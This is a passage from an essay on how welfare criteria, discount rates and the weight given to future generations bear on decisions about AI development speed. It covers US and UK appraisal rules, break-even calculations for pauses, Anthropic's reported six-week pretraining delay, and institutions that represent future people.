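A planner who is unsure which criterion is right could divide influence among several. In a moral parliament, an idea associated with Bostrom, each ethical view gets imaginary delegates in proportion to how plausible the planner finds it. The delegates bargain and then vote.

If the delegates could only vote on the running example, the larger side would win. Delegates for the existing-people criterion, maximin and a 3% discount rate would vote to launch, while those for the total view and the long-run average would vote to wait. Under simple majority rule, a view with 51% of the delegates could win every vote, so the parliament might neglect the same generations as that view does.

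Bargaining helps when the options are more flexible. In the main case of Bostrom's timing model, the best wait was about 9.5 years for people alive now and about 39 years for the total view. A 20-year wait would reduce the life expectancy of people alive now by only about a tenth. Compared with a 9.5-year wait, it would raise humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 91%, about three-quarters of the improvement from waiting 39 years. Each side would lose fairly little, so 20 years is a plausible bargain.

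Whether a parliament passes the dictatorship tests depends on its members and its rules. If it adds up its delegates' scores, and one delegate uses discounting while another uses the long-run average, it is Chichilnisky's mixture and has the same difficulty in finding a best plan. If every delegate discounts, even at different rates, the combined score is still a dictatorship of the present, for the same reason that a single discounted sum is.

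## Applying the criteria to AI policy

Governments seldom name a welfare criterion, but their rules for cost-benefit analysis imply one. The rules set whose gains and losses count, how quickly to discount later ones and, in Britain, the year in which to stop counting. In the United States and Britain, the result is a discounted sum of benefits to the country's own residents, which makes it a dictatorship of the present. AI companies follow no such rules when they decide how fast to train their models, so their criterion has to be inferred from the reasons they give.

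### Official discount rates

US agencies returned to older, higher discount rates in 2025. The Biden administration's 2023 version of Circular A-4, the guidance for analysing regulations, had set a default of 2%, with lower rates for distant effects, according to a summary by the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. President Trump revoked it by executive order and restored the 2003 version, which uses 3% and 7%, according to EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy*. For public investment, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94* (Vought, 2025) reinstated a 1992 circular whose standard rate is 7%. The White House budget office also publishes new rates every year, but OMB (2026) limits them to leasing decisions and cost-effectiveness studies.

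Britain has moved the other way. In October 2026, HM Treasury cut the headline discount rate in *The Green Book* (2013), its manual for appraising public spending and regulation, from 3.5% to 3%. This was the first significant change in 25 years, according to the University of York (2026). It followed *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, an independent review by the economists Freeman and Groom (2026). Ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part. The announcement gives only the new headline rate, so the long-run British figures below use the schedule that the review recommended.

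| Rule | Yearly rate | What $1 million of damage in 100 years counts for today |
|---|---|---|
| US, higher rate | 7% | $1,150 |
| US, lower rate | 3% | $52,000 |
| US, 2023 rules (revoked) | 2%, then lower | at least $138,000 |
| UK, before October 2026 | 3.5%, then 3% and 2.5% | $51,000 |
| UK, as the review recommended | 3%, then 2.5% and 2.25% | $78,000 |
| UK, recommended for "social insurance" | 1.5%, then 1% and 0.75% | $339,000 |

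The present value of a benefit a century away differs 45-fold between the two US discount rates, so an agency that reports results at both may find a project worthwhile at one rate but not the other. The 2003 circular lets agencies add a lower rate as a further test when a rule has important effects on later generations.

All these rates discount consumption, and only a small part of the British rate is pure time preference. The old 3.5% consisted of 0.5% for pure time preference, 2% for growth and 1% for catastrophic risk. Freeman and Groom keep the 0.5%, which gives the wellbeing of people 100 years from now 61% of the weight given to that of people today. In the running example, launching now is better only if wellbeing is discounted at more than 1.6%. A planner who used 0.5% would therefore wait, while an official who mistakenly applied the 3% headline rate to wellbeing would launch now.

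If an analyst keeps the money value of a life fixed, 1,000 deaths a century from now count as 52 deaths today at a 3% discount rate, and as about one at 7%. Freeman and Groom would let the value of health rise with income, and they accept 2% a year as a default. On their schedule, the 1,000 deaths count as about 560.

Since 2018, British appraisals have also left out effects beyond 125 years, as HM Treasury notes. Suppose a project brings the same benefit every year forever, and the last recommended discount rate, 2.25%, continues indefinitely. If the benefit is a fixed sum of money, the years after the 125th contain only 5% of its discounted value, so the cut-off hardly matters. If the benefit is a fixed number of lives, each worth 2% more every year, those years contain 72%. Freeman and Groom would replace the standard rates beyond 125 years with an explicit analysis of welfare. They recommend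 the same for "transformational" projects, which may change the growth rate of the whole economy, and a decision about transformative AI would surely qualify.

The lower discount rate proposed for social insurance applies to projects that pay off in disasters, such as pandemic preparedness and defences against the largest terrorist attacks, because an extra pound does more good when a disaster has left people poor. AI safety work seems to belong in this group, but the reasoning fits disasters with survivors better than extinction, which would leave nobody to receive the pound.

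### Whether ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough

Even a criterion that ignores future generations may justify far more spending on safety than governments now approve. Shulman and Thornley argue this in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next 100 years: a 10% risk from AI, 3% from engineered pandemics and 5% from full-scale nuclear war. If the three are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.9 × 0.97 × 0.95), or about 17%. If that risk is the same in every decade, it comes to 1.85% per decade. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people. The world's population is projected to stay below nine billion until 2035, so an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe is at least 5/9 of 1.85%. After adjusting slightly for people who die of something else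 first, that risk is about 1% per decade, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

At the $10 million that US agencies typically assign to a life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. With 340 million Americans, a $100 billion programme would break even if it removed about 0.3% of the decade's 1% risk of catastrophe. Jones's model, which also counts only people alive now, supported spending many times what the world spends today.

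Shulman and Thornley contrast this with the common longtermist argument that failing to bring future generations into existence would be an overwhelming loss. Many people reject that premise, and it would require governments to impose extreme sacrifices on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. Shulman and Thornley call such a policy "democratically unacceptable" because most people have limited concern for the existence of future generations, and they conclude that governments cannot base their catastrophe policy on this argument.

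Shulman and Thornley think longtermists can still try to persuade voters to pay for projects that do little for people alive now but could matter greatly later, such as refuges from which civilisation could recover, and that governments should fund these projects as far as voters are willing. In return, they want longtermists to commit to ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics. They expect a policy based on this analysis to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strongly longtermist one.

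I doubt this last claim holds for every kind of decision.

Ignoring future generations plausibly makes little difference to the risk when the decision is about safety spending, because returns diminish. In Jones's model, counting 1,000 future populations multiplied the best budget but removed little more of the risk. The claim is much less plausible for decisions about speed. In the main case of Bostrom's timing model, the longer wait that the total view favoured raised humanity's chance of survival from 80% to 95%. A cost-benefit analysis that counts only living people has to include the cures they would miss during a delay, so it can support both a large safety budget and an early launch.

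The risk estimates can also be disputed. Nothing like these catastrophes has ever happened, and Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that their AI figures are the most speculative. If the true risks were a hundred times lower, the $100 billion programme would have to remove more than a quarter of the total risk to break even. That would be much harder, but the argument holds as long as the risks exceed some low value, even if Ord's figures are wrong.

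A defender of longtermist policy could add that democracies already use constitutions and courts to restrain majorities and protect people who would lose every vote. Pigou's view of government as a trustee for the unborn supports similar limits. This reply supports some protection for future people, but it does not show that voters must accept unlimited sacrifices.

National analysis leaves out most living people too. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026) defines social value as value to residents of the United Kingdom, who are less than 1% of humanity. If a British programme made AI safer for everyone, an analysis using this definition would count less than 1% of the lives it protected. Outcomes that kill nobody, such as a permanent dictatorship, are also hard to value in ordinary analysis, because no market shows what people would pay to avoid them.

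### What a pause has to achieve

The same kind of arithmetic gives a break-even point for delay. Suppose AI would immediately end the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom cites. A six-week delay would then mean 42 × 170,000, or about 7.1 million, more deaths. Extinction would kill about eight billion people, so under a criterion that counts only existing people, the delay is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 7.1 million divided by eight billion, or about 0.09 percentage points.

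On the total view, the required reduction in extinction risk is about 12,500 times smaller if 10¹⁴ people are still to come, the lowest of Greaves and MacAskill's estimates. But that assumes nothing else can end humanity during the delay. If other dangers threaten extinction at 0.1% a year, and AI would remove them, the delay must reduce the risk from AI by at least enough to offset the added risk from those dangers.

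| Delay in AI's arrival | Deaths during the delay | Existing people only | Total view, no other dangers | Total view, other dangers of 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 days | 425,000 | 0.005 | 0.0000004 | 0.0007 |
| 6 weeks | 7.1 million | 0.09 | 0.000007 | 0.012 |
| 126 days | 21 million | 0.27 | 0.00002 | 0.035 |
| 1 year | 62 million | 0.78 | 0.00006 | 0.10 |

The last three columns give the required fall in extinction risk, in percentage points. When other dangers are included, the total view reduces the fall required for a six-week delay by a factor of about eight, rather than 12,500.

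Most corrections to the existing-people figures make them smaller. AI would not prevent every death immediately, and if it prevented half of them, the bar would halve. People who die during the delay would have benefited only if the launch had succeeded, so a 20% risk of failure lowers the bar for a six-week delay from 0.09 to about 0.07. If AI cured diseases without stopping ageing, those who died during the delay would mostly be old people, with fewer years to gain than the average person killed in an extinction.

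The length of a short delay matters less than it appears from the table, because a longer delay also allows more safety work. At a 20% risk, waiting is better on the existing-people count if safety work removes more than about 4% of the risk a year, whether the delay lasts a week or six months. At a 50% risk, 1.6% a year is enough. The dispute over a brief pause is therefore mainly about how quickly safety work would reduce the risk.

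### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company wanted a higher standard of alignment and security than it had, and needed time to protect the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy it. No incident had prompted the decision. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

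The six-week delay applies to one training run, while the company's other research continues. In *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) reports the AI Futures Project's median estimate that this delays dangerous capabilities by two to three days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. If the benefits of AI arrive later by the same amount, the delay leads to 340,000 to 510,000 deaths. To make up for them, it must cut extinction risk by about 0.005 percentage points, or one part in 4,000 of a starting risk of 20%.

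Six weeks of work on security and alignment could plausibly achieve that, though nobody has measured whether it will. The harm from a delay depends on how much later AI arrives, and the benefit depends on what the staff do with the time. A delay that barely slows the field can therefore be worthwhile if the work is useful, and it does little harm to living people if the work is wasted.

Competition could reverse the result. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's post, imagines a company that believes it has an 80% chance of a good outcome, against 60% for its rivals. If a delay raised the chance that a rival finished first by one percentage point, it would add 0.2 points of risk, about 40 times the 0.005 points by which the delay must reduce risk. Another commenter asked whether the company might have reached a natural gap between training runs, in which case the delay would have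 almost no drawbacks or benefits.

Amodei's reasons for going ahead with AI centre on people alive now. He entered the field hoping for treatments for major diseases, and he also lists science, poverty reduction and the quality of human life. In his September essay, he recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. His reasons for slowing down include cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI systems, and he opposes a full stop partly because authoritarian states might build AI first. Someone who counted only existing people could accept all of these reasons. They are also compatible with the total view, so they do not show how much weight he gives to people not yet born.

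Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Lifland thinks this matters more than the training delay. Keeping to it throughout a period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all white-collar work by about four. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and the 60-day wait that Amodei proposes for legislation would delay it by 126. The delays are this short because research would continue with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both are much shorter than the extra year or two that he thinks could greatly reduce the risk.

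Critics want a much greater slowdown. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small will take many years and an agreement with China. If only existing people count, a five-year delay would lose about 310 million lives and would have to cut the risk by 3.9 percentage points to offset that loss, for example from 20% to about 16%. One company would find that hard to achieve, but it is a modest target for an international programme if Lifland is right about how much safety work remains.

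### What the public wants

Surveys suggest that people would like AI to develop more slowly. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a group campaigning for tighter control of AI, published a poll of 2,000 US adults. In it, 64% said that superhuman AI should not be built until it is proven safe, or should never be built, while only 5% favoured fast development without regulation. A preference for delay does not show concern for future generations, because someone who cared only about surviving an AI catastrophe themselves would give the same answer.

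Questions about extinction come closer to testing that concern, and the answers depend on what people assume about the future. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), the psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought that the difference between the second and third outcomes was a greater loss than the difference between the first and second. About three-quarters thought so when asked to assume that humanity would have a very good future if it survived.

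These results give Shulman and Thornley some support, since most people do not start from the longtermist premise. But they also show that concern for future people can change, so policy need not take it as given. Neither survey asked people how much of their own income or life expectancy they would give up for future people, which a planner would need to know.

### Institutions for future generations

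In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Declaration on Future Generations as an annex to the Pact for the Future. The declaration commits them to take account of future generations in their decisions, including decisions about new technologies, and they plan to review progress at the General Assembly session that opens in 2028. It is not legally binding and sets no discount rate or limit on acceptable risk, so an official could comply with it and still use a 7% discount rate.

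Wales went further with a 2015 law that requires public bodies to consider long-term effects and created a Future Generations Commissioner, who can review their decisions and make recommendations but cannot block decisions. In 2019 the Welsh government cancelled a planned motorway near Newport that the commissioner had opposed, although a planning inspector had recommended building it. The first minister gave the cost and the environmental damage as his reasons, so it is hard to tell how much the commissioner's opposition contributed.

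Institutions with more influence can be short-lived. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a commissioner for future generations, who could examine bills and ask for time to prepare an opinion. Future people had no vote on whether to keep the post, and parliament let it lapse after a single term, partly because members thought it interfered too much.

The clearest case of a changed decision came in 2021, when Germany's Constitutional Court ruled that the country's climate law left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. Parliament then raised the 2030 reduction target from 55% to 65% and moved the date for climate neutrality from 2050 to 2045. But the court relied mainly on the future freedom of the complainants, many of them young, and said that unborn people have no enforceable individual rights. A criterion that counts only existing people, but over a long horizon,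 would have supported much the same ruling.

Experiments offer some evidence that giving future generations a representative can change decisions. In *Negotiating with the Future* (2017), Yoshio Kamijo and colleagues had groups of three choose between a larger payment for themselves and an option that left more for later groups. When one member was assigned to speak for the later groups, 60% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 28% otherwise. The stakes were small sums of money, so the experiment doesn't show whether such a representative could delay an AI launch worth trillions of dollars.

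### Checking an AI policy analysis

A reader can find the criterion behind an analysis of AI policy, stated or not, with four checks.

1. **Who is counted?** Look for the population that the analysis multiplies by. It may be the residents of one country, everyone alive, or everyone who might ever live. Check whether extinction counts only as deaths or also as the loss of later lives, and whether AI systems count.
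2. **What rate is used, and on what?** Separate pure time preference from the allowance for growth and from any allowance for extinction. A rate of 3% may be reasonable for income and far too high for survival. If the analysis already includes the risk of a failed launch, the rate should not include it again.
3. **What happens after the horizon?** Find the last year that affects the result. Then suppose that the recommended policy ends humanity the year after, while the alternative leads to a good future. If the recommendation stays the same, the analysis gives no protection to anyone born later.
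4. **Does the ranking flip?** Repeat the calculation for existing people only and for the total view, with the same facts. A six-week delay that cuts extinction risk by 0.05 percentage points fails the first count, which requires 0.09, and passes the second, which requires 0.012 if other dangers are 0.1% a year. A delay that cuts the risk by half a point passes both.

Official British analyses may make the last check harder. Freeman and Groom advise against testing several discount rates, because they want the Treasury to state one best view of social welfare. They would instead have analyses of long-term projects list undiscounted benefits year by year, so that people can debate fairness separately. Readers could then apply any discount rate to those figures. If changing the rate reverses the ranking, better forecasts of AI risk may not settle the disagreement, because the two sides are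 counting different people.
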